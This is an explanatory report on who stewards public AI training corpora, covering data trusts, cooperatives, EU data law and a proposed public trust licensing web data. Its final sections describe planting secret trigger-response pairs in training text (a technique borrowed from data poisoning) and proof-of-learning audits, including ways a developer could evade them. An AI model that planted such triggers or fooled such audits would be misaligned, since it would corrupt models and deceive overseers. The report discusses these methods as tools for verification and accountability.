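# Governance of public AI training datasets: data trusts, cooperatives and commons institutions

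## Public training corpora and the bodies that hold them

A training corpus is a collection of text, images or other data assembled to train AI models. AI companies keep many corpora private, but non-profits, libraries, universities and governments hold others, including some of the largest. A corpus's steward is the body that holds it and decides what enters it, what leaves it and who may use it. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, has archived web pages since 2007 and gives copies to anyone. LAION, a German non-profit association, published LAION-5B, a list of several billion image links that developers used to train image generators.

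Lawyers and technologists have proposed more formal arrangements. In a data trust, trustees manage data for named beneficiaries. A data cooperative belongs to the members whose data it holds. Part of the case for such bodies is fairness to the people the data comes from. It is harder to say whether they would also yield better data for training safe models.

### Pretraining

A language model begins as a network whose parameters, or numerical settings, have random values. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program runs text through the network in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The program then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next, which lowers the average of −log p(next token | the tokens before it) over the corpus. Researchers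 often report a version of this quantity as bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of a test text, where lower is better. Grammar, facts and habits of argument all help with prediction, so the model acquires them, together with whatever else the text contains.

*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) reports that recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. That is more writing than anyone could commission, so developers used what people had already published: Wikipedia, old books, scientific papers, software and above all ordinary web pages. *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) says that about 60% of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from Common Crawl. The largest companies now seem to run their own crawlers, while open models still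 draw the vast majority of their pretraining text from public sources. Hall has a stake in the matter because the essay's publisher, Open Athena, trains open models.

Public corpora matter much less to posttraining, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and carry out work. According to Hall, pretraining uses documents, while posttraining uses tasks. A task needs a setting, a goal, tools and some way to grade the result, and public records rarely preserve all of these. SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, drew on just over 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 public projects, but only 2,294 yielded usable tasks. Any safety benefit from better stewardship of public corpora will therefore have to come mostly through pretraining.

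### From a web page to a model

Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, works through the record of one page, the World Wide Web Consortium's specification of XML, a markup language. Before Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, fetches a page, it must check robots.txt, a plain text file in which the site's operator lists the parts of the site that crawlers should not visit. The rules can apply to all crawlers or to one by name. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that an operator can block CCBot with a rule that names it, or slow it down by raising a delay setting. Google recognises a separate name, Google-Extended, for sites that want to stay out of some of its AI products.

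Site operators rely on robots.txt as their main opt-out, a notice that content must not be collected or used. But crawlers can ignore the file, and only the person who controls a site can use it, so it doesn't help a writer whose essay sits on somebody else's website. It also applies only to future visits. To have a steward delete pages it already holds, the operator needs to send a removal request.

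On 13 June 2021, Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, requested the XML specification under two spellings of its address. The spelling in capitals produced a redirect, which Common Crawl stored in a side collection of unsuccessful requests. The lower-case spelling returned the page, which went into a WARC file, the standard archive format for crawled pages. The page's entry has three records: the request, the server's complete response, including the HTML, and notes on the capture. Together they take up 55,091 bytes after compression. A line in an index gives the file, the starting position and the length, so a researcher can extract this page alone. The index to a recent crawl has around 3.6 billion entries, and Thompson calculates that any address can be looked up with about 21 comparisons in a master list and 12 more in a block of 3,000 lines.

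Common Crawl also issues two lighter versions of every crawl. WAT files hold only metadata about the responses, and WET files hold only the text. The WARC files, which hold the full record, take up 86.19 tebibytes compressed for the October 2026 crawl, and the WET files take up 5.85, according to Common Crawl's *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). This is roughly 44 kilobytes a page for the WARC files and 3 for the WET files.

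Developers rarely train on a raw crawl. They use a derived dataset, made by filtering or reworking another dataset. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, 2026), whose authors include two Common Crawl engineers, lists nine datasets derived directly from Common Crawl, including C4, FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC. Their makers start from the same archive and compete on how they filter it. They identify the language of the text, remove duplicates and score the rest for quality.

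A current example is Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens introduced in December 2026 in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026). Older pipelines extract text from HTML with hand-written rules and reject weak documents with small classifiers. Liang used a language model for both steps, prompted with a plain-language specification of useful training data. The model either turned a page's HTML into training text or discarded the page. Running a large model on the whole web would cost too much, so Liang trained a chain of three small models to imitate it. The chain matched the large model on 94.6% of decisions to keep or discard a page.

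The large model produced 13.5 times as many tokens from a fixed pool of pages as the DCLM method and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC. Test models that Liang trained on its output needed up to 12.9% fewer bits per byte than models trained on either of the other two datasets. The largest test model had only 2.9 billion parameters, and bits per byte measures prediction, so the experiment does not show how such a model would behave with users. The specification is more interesting for governance because it works as an editorial policy for the web. The maker of the derived dataset writes it and does not need to consult Common Crawl or the people who wrote the pages.

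Model builders then mix datasets. For Marin, an open model project, Held describes a catalogue of 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens. Most of the volume came from a few organisations, such as NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI, whose datasets derive from Common Crawl and other large public archives. The Marin team removed 2.33 billion duplicates from 18.71 billion documents and sorted the rest into 200 groups by topic and quality. The team then used more than 1,000 small training runs to help decide how often to train the model on each group. The XML specification might have arrived through several datasets and had all but one copy removed. It might also have been placed in a group that was used many times in training, or hardly ever.

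One derived dataset can reach many models. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, 2025) reports a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, which Common Crawl hosts alongside its own archive. It also reports a model that took 7.2 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens from that corpus, so some of the text must have been used more than once. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, lists just over a trillion tokens from two later editions of the corpus. A finished model consists of parameters and contains no list of the pages used to train it.

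### Common Crawl and LAION

Common Crawl is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. It reports an archive of more than 300 billion pages, which Amazon hosts for free. The October 2026 crawl ran from 5 to 18 October and collected 2.16 billion pages from 34.3 million registered domains. About 830 million of the page addresses were new to Common Crawl. The October 2025 crawl collected 2.61 billion pages. Both totals are below the 3 to 5 billion new pages a month that Common Crawl advertises on its home page. Each crawl is a sample of the web, and some captures are incomplete because Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, cuts off files at 5 mebibytes. The limit was 1 mebibyte until March 2025.

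LAION drew its image datasets from the same archive. According to LAION (2023), they contain more than 5.85 billion entries but no images. Each entry in LAION-5B pairs the address of a picture with a caption from the page where it appeared. Anyone who wants to train on the pictures has to download them from the original websites, and because websites change, two people who do this a year apart will end up with different collections. LAION can delete an entry, but it cannot remove the picture from the original website or delete copies that others have already made. It withdrew the datasets in December 2023, after Stanford researchers reported links to suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

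### What a steward decides

A steward has to decide what to add to a corpus, what to remove, who gets access, who pays and who is responsible for mistakes. Even a steward with no written policy decides these things, because failing to act also has consequences.

Mistakes about which pages to collect are the hardest to repair later because, as Paris points out, no filter can recover a page that Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, never fetched. Common Crawl leaves most filtering to others, and the Mozilla Foundation (2024) describes this lack of curation as deliberate, but Common Crawl still makes some choices about its data. By its own estimate, about 43% of what it crawls is in English, and in response to demand for other languages it started a project in which volunteers suggest sites to crawl. It has also published quality and topic labels from IBM alongside its data, which lets users filter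 the pages without changing the archive.

Maintainers usually remove material from a public corpus because someone asks. Common Crawl encourages publishers to use robots.txt, processes legal requests as they arrive and publishes a register of them. It remains in dispute with publishers over claims in an Atlantic investigation, which PPC Land covered in *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Deletion makes research harder to reproduce. The Marin team does not republish the datasets it uses, so when a creator withdraws something, the next build of the Marin corpus lacks it too. Held accepts that nobody can then reproduce the earlier corpus exactly.

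A steward can open a dataset to everyone or set up access tiers, each with its own conditions, such as open download, approved users only, or work inside a secure computing environment. Common Crawl has the simplest arrangement, in which anyone may download everything. Amazon covers the hosting, but users must pay for their own computing, so the archive is most useful to those who can afford to process it. Because of this cost, several of the studies Thompson reviews used 1% or less of a crawl.

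Common Crawl's terms of use place the legal duties on users. Purdue RCAC, a university computing centre with its own copy of the text from the January 2026 crawl, passes the same terms on to its researchers, who must obey the law and respect intellectual property and privacy. The Mozilla Foundation argues that Common Crawl and AI builders share responsibility for mistakes, and it found the builders careless. Popular filtered versions removed pornography and the text of navigation menus but left much other problematic material in place. Filters have improved a great deal since 2024, but a specification like the one behind Atlantic-CC describes useful training data, which can still be harmful.

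### Three meanings of "public"

A corpus is publicly available if anyone can obtain a copy, publicly owned if a state or another public institution holds it, and a data commons if the community around it makes and enforces the rules for its use. A corpus can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, though people often treat them as the same. Anyone can download Common Corpus, a large collection of rights-cleared text, but a private company, Pleias, curates it. A government may own a corpus and withhold it from the public, and a cooperative may run a data commons that only its members can use.

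"Commons" causes the most confusion. The GovLab's *Data Commons for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines data commons as "collaboratively governed data ecosystems" and counts 60 examples in more than 20 countries. Examples added that August included FineWeb 2, a filtered version of Common Crawl's multilingual text, and the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text, which anyone may reuse, from the research group EleutherAI. The GovLab's short entries for both describe the contents but not who makes the rules. Hall uses the word even more loosely, for all the knowledge that people have left freely available online. Common Crawl may not meet the GovLab's stricter definition, because outsiders can suggest sites and contribute datasets, but the foundation runs the crawler and sets the terms.

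The difference affects what counts as evidence. A good model trained on freely downloadable text is some evidence that the text is good, but it does not show whether shared rule-making would have improved the text.

| Steward | Legal form | What it holds | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | US non-profit | Whole web pages, more than 300 billion | Anyone, under its terms of use |
| LAION | German non-profit association | Image links and captions, 5.85 billion entries | Anyone until the withdrawal of December 2023; LAION issued a cleaned edition in 2024 |
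| EleutherAI | US non-profit | The Common Pile: openly licensed and public domain text | Anyone |
| Harvard Law School Library | Part of a private university | Institutional Books: nearly one million public domain books | Developers and researchers who train or test language models |
| National Library of Scotland | Public body | Data Foundry: digitised collections in formats ready for machine learning | Anyone |
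| Pleias | Private company | Common Corpus: rights-cleared text, including government records and scientific literature | Anyone |

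## Trusts, cooperatives and other legal forms for holding data

Non-profits, universities and public bodies hold most large public corpora, rather than the trusts and cooperatives that some lawyers and computer scientists have proposed since the late 2010s. A steward's legal form determines who makes its decisions, whose interests they must serve, who can sue it and what happens to the data if it closes. Legal form has less influence on what goes into a corpus, because a trust and a charity could adopt the same filtering rules.

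### Four ways to hold data

| Form | Who decides | Whom the holder must serve | What people can enforce | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Trustees, within the terms of the trust | The beneficiaries | Beneficiaries can ask a court to enforce the terms | When the terms provide, or when all the beneficiaries are adults and agree to end it |
| Cooperative | Members, usually with one vote each, and the board they elect | The members | Members can replace the board and enforce the articles | Members vote to dissolve it |
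| Non-profit foundation or association | A board, which the members elect if it is an association | The purposes in the founding documents | Public authorities can enforce charitable purposes; an association's members can enforce its statutes | The board or members dissolve it, and a charity's assets go to another charitable or public purpose |
| Contract-based pool | The parties, as their agreement provides | Nobody, unless the agreement says so | Each party can sue the others for breach | The agreement expires or the parties terminate it |

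In a trust, one person holds something for the benefit of another. The settlor, who sets up the trust, hands over the asset and fixes the terms. The trustee then controls the asset but has a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act only in the beneficiaries' interests. This duty is stricter than the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. According to *Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019), trustees who face a claim must show that they acted loyally and prudently, so beneficiaries don't have to prove that they didn't. Trustees may take a fee for their work but may not otherwise profit from the trust.

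Members of a data cooperative can vote on its policy as well as complain when someone breaks the rules. In *Data Cooperatives*, Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher (2025) describe organisations whose members pool their data, keep the rights over their own part and share the benefits. As in a trust, the people in charge have a fiduciary duty. A cooperative depends on its members taking part, and Mendonça and colleagues count engagement among the main difficulties, along with coordination and growth. Delacroix and Lawrence point out that a trust's terms could require the trustees to consult the beneficiaries continuously, which would make it work much like a cooperative.

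A foundation has a purpose and a board but no members. Channel Islands law therefore provides for a guardian, an independent officer who holds the foundation to its purpose. An American charity such as Common Crawl is similar, but its main outside check is state officials. Someone whose web page is in Common Crawl's archive can use copyright or privacy law against it, but has no vote. LAION is a German association and has members, but most of the photographers whose pictures it lists have not joined.

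A contract-based pool may have no separate organisation. Several companies might sign one agreement about what each will contribute and what the others may do with it. CMS, a law firm, counts such a framework as a possible data trust even if it creates no legal entity or fiduciary duties, so an arrangement's name is a poor guide to its legal form. Outsiders, including the people the data describes, usually cannot enforce the agreement. The parties also need to agree in advance on what happens to copies when one of them leaves. The Food Standards Agency's *Food Data Trust* (2021), a legal report on a proposed British scheme, has a chapter on termination and winding up.

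### The case for bottom-up data trusts

Delacroix, a legal scholar, and Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, begin with how people give data away. A single purchase or message reveals little, so no one decision to share seems worth resisting, but years of purchases and messages reveal a great deal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over data about them, including the rights to see it, have it erased and move it to another service, but few people use them. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study in which some large organisations said they had never received an access request, although the right had existed for more than 15 years.

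They think ownership would not help much, because an owner who had to deal alone with a large company would still lack the time and knowledge to bargain with it. They propose that people pool their rights and place them with independent trustees, under terms that state the trust's purpose. The trustees then negotiate with a company on behalf of everyone in the trust. If the company accepts the terms, the trustees can use the right to portability to supply it with data, and if it later breaks the terms, they can demand erasure. A company can easily ignore one person who threatens to leave, but it might change its terms to keep the data of a million people. The data can stay with the company that collected it, or in a store that each person controls, while the trustees exercise the rights.

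The trustees' independence is essential to the scheme. Jack Balkin, an American law professor, suggested offering online companies incentives to accept limited fiduciary duties towards their users. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a company cannot be loyal to its users while trying to earn as much as possible from their data for its shareholders. They compare such a company to a doctor who earns a commission on the drugs she prescribes.

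Delacroix and Lawrence also want many trusts, so that people can choose. One trust might share data freely with medical researchers while another sought the highest price, and people could switch as their views changed. For this to work, new trusts have to be easy to set up, and data has to be secure, portable and erasable. In 2019 the law only partly met these conditions. The right to portability covered only data that a person had provided, and only where the company relied on consent or a contract to process it. Companies could refuse erasure on several grounds, and they had a month to answer a request for access, whereas Delacroix and Lawrence imagine trusts exchanging data within milliseconds.

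Their article raises several problems that it does not solve. People who already understand the risks are the most likely to join, so trusts might strengthen those who need help least. Governments could place everyone in a default public trust and let people leave, as with default pension schemes, but Delacroix and Lawrence are wary of the paternalism. Leaving is also complicated when the data concerns several people, as genomes and recordings from a smart device in a shared home do. A strict duty is of little use to beneficiaries if the trustee has no money or insurance to compensate them.

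### Can a trust hold data?

A 2019 legal report for the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, rejected the idea of a true data trust. The report argued that a trust needs property and that data is not property, so the trustees would have nothing to hold. The English case *Oxford v Moss* (1978) supports this argument. A student was accused of stealing the contents of an examination paper, and the court decided that confidential information was not intangible property. *Key Takeaways Digital Assets Roundtable*, the law firm Edwin Coe's account of a meeting it held in January 2026, quotes its legal director, Christopher Pollard, as saying that under English law "you cannot own data", only control it.

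Delacroix and Lawrence answer that trustees hold rights, which need not be rights of ownership over a thing. A solicitor with a client account, for example, holds a right to payment from the bank on trust for the clients, rather than any particular coins. Trustees also commonly hold intellectual property rights, even though copying a text doesn't use it up. On this view, what matters is which rights the law gives people over their data and whether trustees can hold those rights, not whether data is property.

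In *Data Trusts and Defining Property* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019), the trusts lawyer Ben McFarlane sees no difficulty in a trust of, for example, a contractual right of access to a database. He argues that courts use the word "property" to answer different questions, so a ruling that a person who interferes with someone's data is not automatically liable would leave open whether a trustee could hold rights over that data. English courts have even accepted a trust of a contractual right that its holder could not transfer.

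This seems a good answer to the objection in principle, but it does not give trustees GDPR rights. McFarlane calls it "a big 'if'" whether people can assign them. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit to bring complaints and certain court claims. As Delacroix and Lawrence acknowledge, it does not mention access, erasure or portability, so they think legislators would have to act before trustees could exercise these rights. A company or contract-based pool that wanted to use the rights on people's behalf would face the same problem. The position varies further outside Europe. In 2021 the Data Trusts Initiative, a programme based at the University of Cambridge, compared jurisdictions at a workshop and found that the types of right available differ.

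Lawyers who set up these arrangements tend to avoid the problem. *Introducing Data Trusts*, a guide from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, recommends using a contract or a company in most cases.

### What the pilots did

The ODI ran the first British data trust pilots from December 2018 to the end of March 2019, with government funding. It defined a data trust as a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data, and it states that its data trusts are not legal trusts. It intended them to help organisations share data with one another, whereas Delacroix and Lawrence wanted data trusts to help individuals bargain with organisations.

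One pilot, with the conservation technology network WILDLABS, looked at sharing video and sound recordings from the wild to help combat the illegal wildlife trade. Another, with the waste charity WRAP, examined how companies in the food supply chain could share figures on food waste. The third, in the London borough of Greenwich, had one part on parking for coaches and electric cars and another on sensors on the communal heating system of a council-owned housing block. The London team held interviews and workshops, and drafted a template for planning a data trust.

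The ODI reported "huge demand" for data trusts and concluded that they suited cases where the parties' interests conflict. In the wildlife pilot, academics were collecting data for research, while app developers wanted it to build tools. If trustees are legally liable for their decisions, both sides have more reason to accept them. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that the ODI judged UK trust law "inappropriate" for these arrangements and that each one needed its own structure and rules. Pinsent Masons advised on two of the pilots and helped write the legal report, so its account does not independently confirm the finding.

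Four months of interviews and design work could show that organisations were interested, but not that a data trust works. When the pilots ended, WILDLABS was still looking for money to set one up. The verdict on trust law is also weak evidence against Delacroix and Lawrence, because the ODI had a different kind of body in mind.

The Data Trusts Initiative's projects came closer to their proposal. Gardner (2022) announced the first two: one for the people of Brixham, a small fishing town in Devon, and one for Born in Scotland, a study of pregnancy and childhood development. Universities and hospitals normally run such studies themselves. For Born in Scotland, University of Warwick researchers explored how a trust might govern health data, working with the University of Edinburgh and the Association for Young People's Health. A third project, the General Practice Data Trust, joined the first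 cohort. All three were still being developed in January 2023, according to the University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2023). The university hoped that more people would take part if they understood how researchers would use their data and could give permission in a different way. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and if fewer people refused to join, the data would be less biased. Testing it would require comparing participation with and without a trust.

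### MIDATA

MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit cooperative for health data, has existed since 2015, so it has a longer record than any of the pilots. According to its *Cooperative*, MIDATA stores each person's data in an encrypted account that only the account holder can open, and researchers need that person's permission to use the data. People open free accounts when they join a research project and can stop sharing at any time.

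Membership in MIDATA is separate from having a data account. A member pays a single fee of 40 Swiss francs and receives one vote at the general assembly, according to MIDATA's *Frequently asked questions*. Members elect the administration, vote on changes to the articles and decide how to use any profit, although the cooperative pays no dividends. They also elect an ethics board that reviews researchers' requests, according to a New York Times article by Zoë Hitzig that appears in MIDATA's *My Data*. Members who give notice by 30 September leave at the end of that year, and those who give notice later must wait another year. Former members lose their vote but keep their data accounts.

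MIDATA account holders do not automatically become members of the cooperative, and members don't need an account. People may therefore contribute data without having a vote, and members who have contributed none can help set the rules. MIDATA's description of the cooperative and its FAQ don't give the number of members or account holders, so outsiders cannot tell whether the people who supply the data also govern it or whether a small group votes on their behalf.

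MIDATA also refuses to pay for data. It argues that payment might attract people without the condition under study, or tempt participants to report too often or incorrectly. Stewards of this kind rarely link their rules so directly to the quality of their data. The argument is plausible, but MIDATA presents it as a reason for the policy, not as the result of a trial.

Researchers use the platform. According to Nesta, a British innovation foundation, patients in the first pilot recorded their weight loss and other health data after bariatric surgery and shared them with doctors studying recovery. SERO, an app that MIDATA lists among its successes, won a prize from the Swiss Medical Association in 2024 and the Viktor Award 2025. The awards are evidence that the services are useful, but they reveal little about how much the voting contributed. MIDATA also quotes a 2026 comparison of health data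 intermediaries, in which Jan Oleszczuk-Zygmuntowski found that MIDATA's model did the most to empower the people involved.

### The EU's registers and the digital omnibus

The EU tried to encourage trustworthy go-betweens without requiring any one legal form. According to a Council of the EU text, the 2022 Data Governance Act covers, among other things, data intermediation services and data altruism organisations. An intermediation service connects people or companies that have data with others who want to use it. A data altruism organisation gathers data that people offer voluntarily for purposes such as medical research. Intermediation services must notify a national authority before they start work, while altruism organisations may apply for recognition. The European Commission publishes a register of each.

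*The Data Governance Act and the EU's move towards facilitating data sharing* (2021) explains that, in the original proposal for the Act, lawmakers expected cooperatives to help people negotiate terms before they consented to any use of their data. National enforcement has been slow. Germany's parliament passed its implementing law only on 26 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act implementing EU Data Governance Act (Regulation 2022/868) was adopted by Parliament*. The law makes the Federal Network Agency the supervisor and allows fines of up to €500,000.

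Few organisations have registered as data intermediaries. *Data Intermediation Services*, a guide from the analytics company SealMetrics, reports 27, not counting data altruism organisations, when 100 to 150 were expected. SealMetrics blames the burden of mandatory registration. Weak demand would also explain the low number, in which case lighter rules would do little to raise it.

The Commission's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law proposed in late 2025, would lighten the rules. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* explains that the package would merge the Data Governance Act into another law, the Data Act. Intermediaries could choose whether to register, and would receive a label of trust if they did. They would no longer need to run the service through a separate legal entity. SealMetrics puts the savings at a one-off €318,750 plus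 €6 million a year. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the omnibus as a whole shifts control towards companies that hold data, and cites the lighter treatment of intermediaries and altruism organisations as one reason.

The text of the Digital Omnibus has changed as it moved through the EU institutions. By April 2026, the Council's draft required data intermediaries to offer fair, transparent and non-discriminatory access, including in their prices, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). Parliament's draft report in June also contained new rules on intermediation, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. A day later, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating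 stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that the next stage is negotiation with Parliament. National leaders had asked in March for agreement on all pending omnibus packages before the end of 2026. The Data Governance Act continues to apply until Parliament and the Council adopt a common text.

### Why scraped text is a poor fit

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, observes that most writing on data governance predates today's large AI models and deals with personal data rather than training data. MIDATA can identify its account holders because each of them opened an account. Common Crawl collects pages from tens of millions of domains, and even a complete list of their owners would miss most of the writers, since one forum may have thousands of contributors using pseudonyms. These writers never joined anything or agreed to any terms, so they have no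 membership to give up if they dislike what the steward does. A web crawl lacks the clear community boundary that comes first in Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources.

GDPR rights belong to the person whom the data describes, while copyright usually belongs to the author or publisher. A newspaper may own the copyright in a report of a trial, and the defendant may have data protection rights over the same report. One trustee could hardly give undivided loyalty to both, since the newspaper might want payment from AI developers and the defendant might want the page removed. A technical manual may contain no personal data, in which case a trust built on GDPR rights would not cover it.

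Copyright avoids the property objection, because trustees already hold copyrights. But the trustees would have to find each owner and persuade them to hand over the right, and text out of copyright has no such right to transfer. A steward that copies pages under an exception to copyright has only a freedom to copy, which gives it no claim against anyone, and McFarlane doubts that a trust can hold a bare freedom.

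Delacroix and Lawrence's trustees have bargaining power because they can withdraw data the company wants. A cooperative of ten thousand writers could set terms for its members' work, but a developer with trillions of tokens from elsewhere might not need that work. The cooperative would have more influence if its members held something scarce, such as medical records or text in a language with little presence online. Trusts and cooperatives therefore look most promising for smaller collections whose contributors are known.

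Under default membership, everyone would belong to a trust unless they objected, so nobody would have to sign up. For web text, this would probably need legislation, and the trustees would have to act for people who disagree about whether AI companies should use their writing at all. Delacroix and Lawrence would let people who disagree choose different trusts, but a scraped page does not show which trust its author would have chosen. A later proposal for a public trust that licenses web data to AI developers is meant to avoid individual enrolment.

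A charity or foundation can start work without enrolling anyone, which probably helps explain why non-profits hold so much of the public web text in use today. The people who wrote that text have no say in how the steward uses it. If they object, they have to rely on copyright law, privacy law or the steward's willingness to listen.

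## The proposal for a public trust that licenses web data to AI developers

A public trust could act for everyone whose work is on the web without asking each of them to join. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes one for countries with many AI developers, such as the United States or the United Kingdom. The trust would collect training data, license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue, and spend the proceeds on the people who produce the data and those who lose work to AI.

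Like Delacroix and Lawrence, Chan and colleagues think that individuals are too weak to bargain alone. The public also bears costs that developers do not. People who get answers from a chatbot stop visiting the sites that supplied its training data, so those sites lose advertising income and contributors. Customers who might have hired an artist generate a picture instead. Chan and colleagues argue that a single body controlling the data could make developers pay towards these costs.

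### What the trust would collect and charge

The trust would scrape the web continually, perhaps starting from Common Crawl's archive, and would curate and document the results. A panel of experts from several fields, including people from marginalised communities, would oversee decisions about what to exclude. The trust would store unsafe material separately instead of deleting it, because a developer who wants to filter out violent images needs examples of them.

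Where a site forbids scraping or its users have chosen restrictive licences, the trust would ask the site to let users opt in. Google, Meta and other large companies also hold huge amounts of user data. The government could invite people to transfer their data to the trust, but Chan and colleagues worry that few would do so, and they also consider making the transfer compulsory. A compulsory transfer could fill the trust with private messages, which would make its security and independence much more important. *Reclaiming the digital commons* (Chan and Bradley, 2023), a shorter version for general readers, adds material from the BBC and the British Library.

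The trust would also hold human-feedback data, which developers use in posttraining. This includes example answers that people write for a model and their rankings of the model's answers. Platforms that hire people for this work could let them place their data in the trust.

Developers would pay a royalty, and the trust could require audits or limit how quickly customers can generate text. Royalties from image generators might go into a fund that gives grants to artists. Chan and colleagues point to Canada, which already shares the proceeds of a levy on cassettes and CDs among its artists. Chan and Bradley call the payment to the wider public a "Digital Commons Dividend" and compare it to the land tax proposed by the economist Henry George, who argued that the community creates the value of land.

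Chan and colleagues leave the royalty rate to negotiation. At 1%, developers with a combined revenue of $50 billion a year would pay $500 million a year. That would fund 25,000 grants of $20,000 each, or less than $1.70 for each of the more than 300 million people in the United States. A royalty of this size could support many artists but would do little about mass unemployment. Chan and colleagues count it as an advantage that the payments would grow if AI companies took over more paid work.

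The trust would fund the collection of people's judgements about which of two answers is less harmful, and publish them for free. These judgements can make models safer, but they are expensive to collect, and a company that pays for them shares the benefit with everyone. The trust would also keep important test questions out of its training corpus, so that a model could not score well by memorising them. Both ideas seem useful, but an ordinary research funder could pay for safety data without controlling access to the web.

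### How the trust would check a developer's training data

Chan and colleagues think a general ban on scraping is infeasible and would hurt researchers and archivists. Under their proposal, a developer would instead promise to train only on the trust's data. The trust would then check that the developer had kept this promise, and that the model offered to customers was the one the trust had examined.

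To find out whether the developer used its data, the trust would edit the text in the corpus to include secret pairs, each an input followed by an unusual response. It would later give the finished model each input and check its responses. A model trained on the corpus should often produce the planted responses, and other models should hardly ever do so. The pairs would have to be hard to find, work after a single pass through the data, and not make the model noticeably worse.

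Chan and colleagues borrowed this technique from data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data to change a model's behaviour. In an earlier experiment, changing 0.01% of a set of captioned images was enough to make a model give a chosen caption to a chosen picture. Chan and colleagues did not know whether any method met all their conditions. A developer could also pass the test by training on both the trust's data and a private scrape.

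Chan and colleagues would detect a private scrape with a method from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). During training, the developer saves copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. It also records the data used between checkpoints and the settings needed to repeat the training. The trust first tests whether the starting parameters look random, since the developer might have begun with a model it had already trained on other data. It then picks some pairs of consecutive checkpoints. For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training with the recorded data and compares the result with the later checkpoint. Hardware introduces small random differences, so the trust rejects the record only if the gap exceeds a set tolerance.

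Repeating every segment would take as much computation as the original training. *Proof-of-Learning* suggests checking the segments in which the parameters changed most, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that no method of choosing segments had a formal guarantee. Random spot checks are easier to analyse. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the trust checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With 5% of segments false and 60 checks, the chance is about 95%.

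| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 60 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The calculation treats each check as an independent draw and assumes that the developer hands over the whole record before it learns which segments the trust will check. It also assumes that retraining exposes every false segment. If retraining exposed only half of them, the chance of detection in the 5% case would fall from 95% to 78%. A developer might also put all its undeclared data in one segment. If that is the only false segment among 10,000, 60 random checks have a 0.6% chance of finding it.

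A forged record might also pass the retraining test itself, in which case more checks would not help. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues had already concluded that nobody could make the method provably robust without a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning.

A developer could keep an honest record and still train the approved model further on privately scraped data before release. To prevent this, the trust would calculate a hash of the approved parameters, a short fingerprint that changes if the parameters do, and give it to the company whose computers run the model. That company would refuse to run a model with a different hash. This does not work for developers that own their computers, so the trust could instead send unusual questions to its own copy of the model and to the public service, and compare the probabilities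 that each gives to possible answers. Chan and colleagues concede that the trust can do little if only the developer has the final parameters.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes newer systems that might help here. They use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's parameters. The proofs are still expensive, and Chan and colleagues expected their own scheme to be costly too, especially if the trust had to monitor several developers. They did not try to cover small teams, who could scrape some data and train a model unnoticed.

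### Later work on proving training data

Researchers have since made planted text more practical. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes secret prompts and responses for pretraining data, with a test whose false-alarm rate can be calculated exactly. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports 36,000 trials of a related method, whose AUC stayed above 0.86 even after full paraphrasing (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection). This is encouraging for a steward, because developers often rewrite web text before training on it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls such markers indisputable evidence of use, which seems too strong for a test with an AUC of 0.86. Markers also can't be used to detect training on unmarked text from elsewhere.

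*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to test a developer's training record with little compute. A model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. A verifier can measure this effect at each checkpoint by subtracting the model's loss, or prediction error, on the document from its average loss on unseen text. The difference should jump at the checkpoint that follows the document's recorded place in training. The method also sets the order of the data with a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single document changes the order, which makes it hard for a developer to invent a different dataset that fits the same checkpoints. With a sample of 1% of the data, the new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

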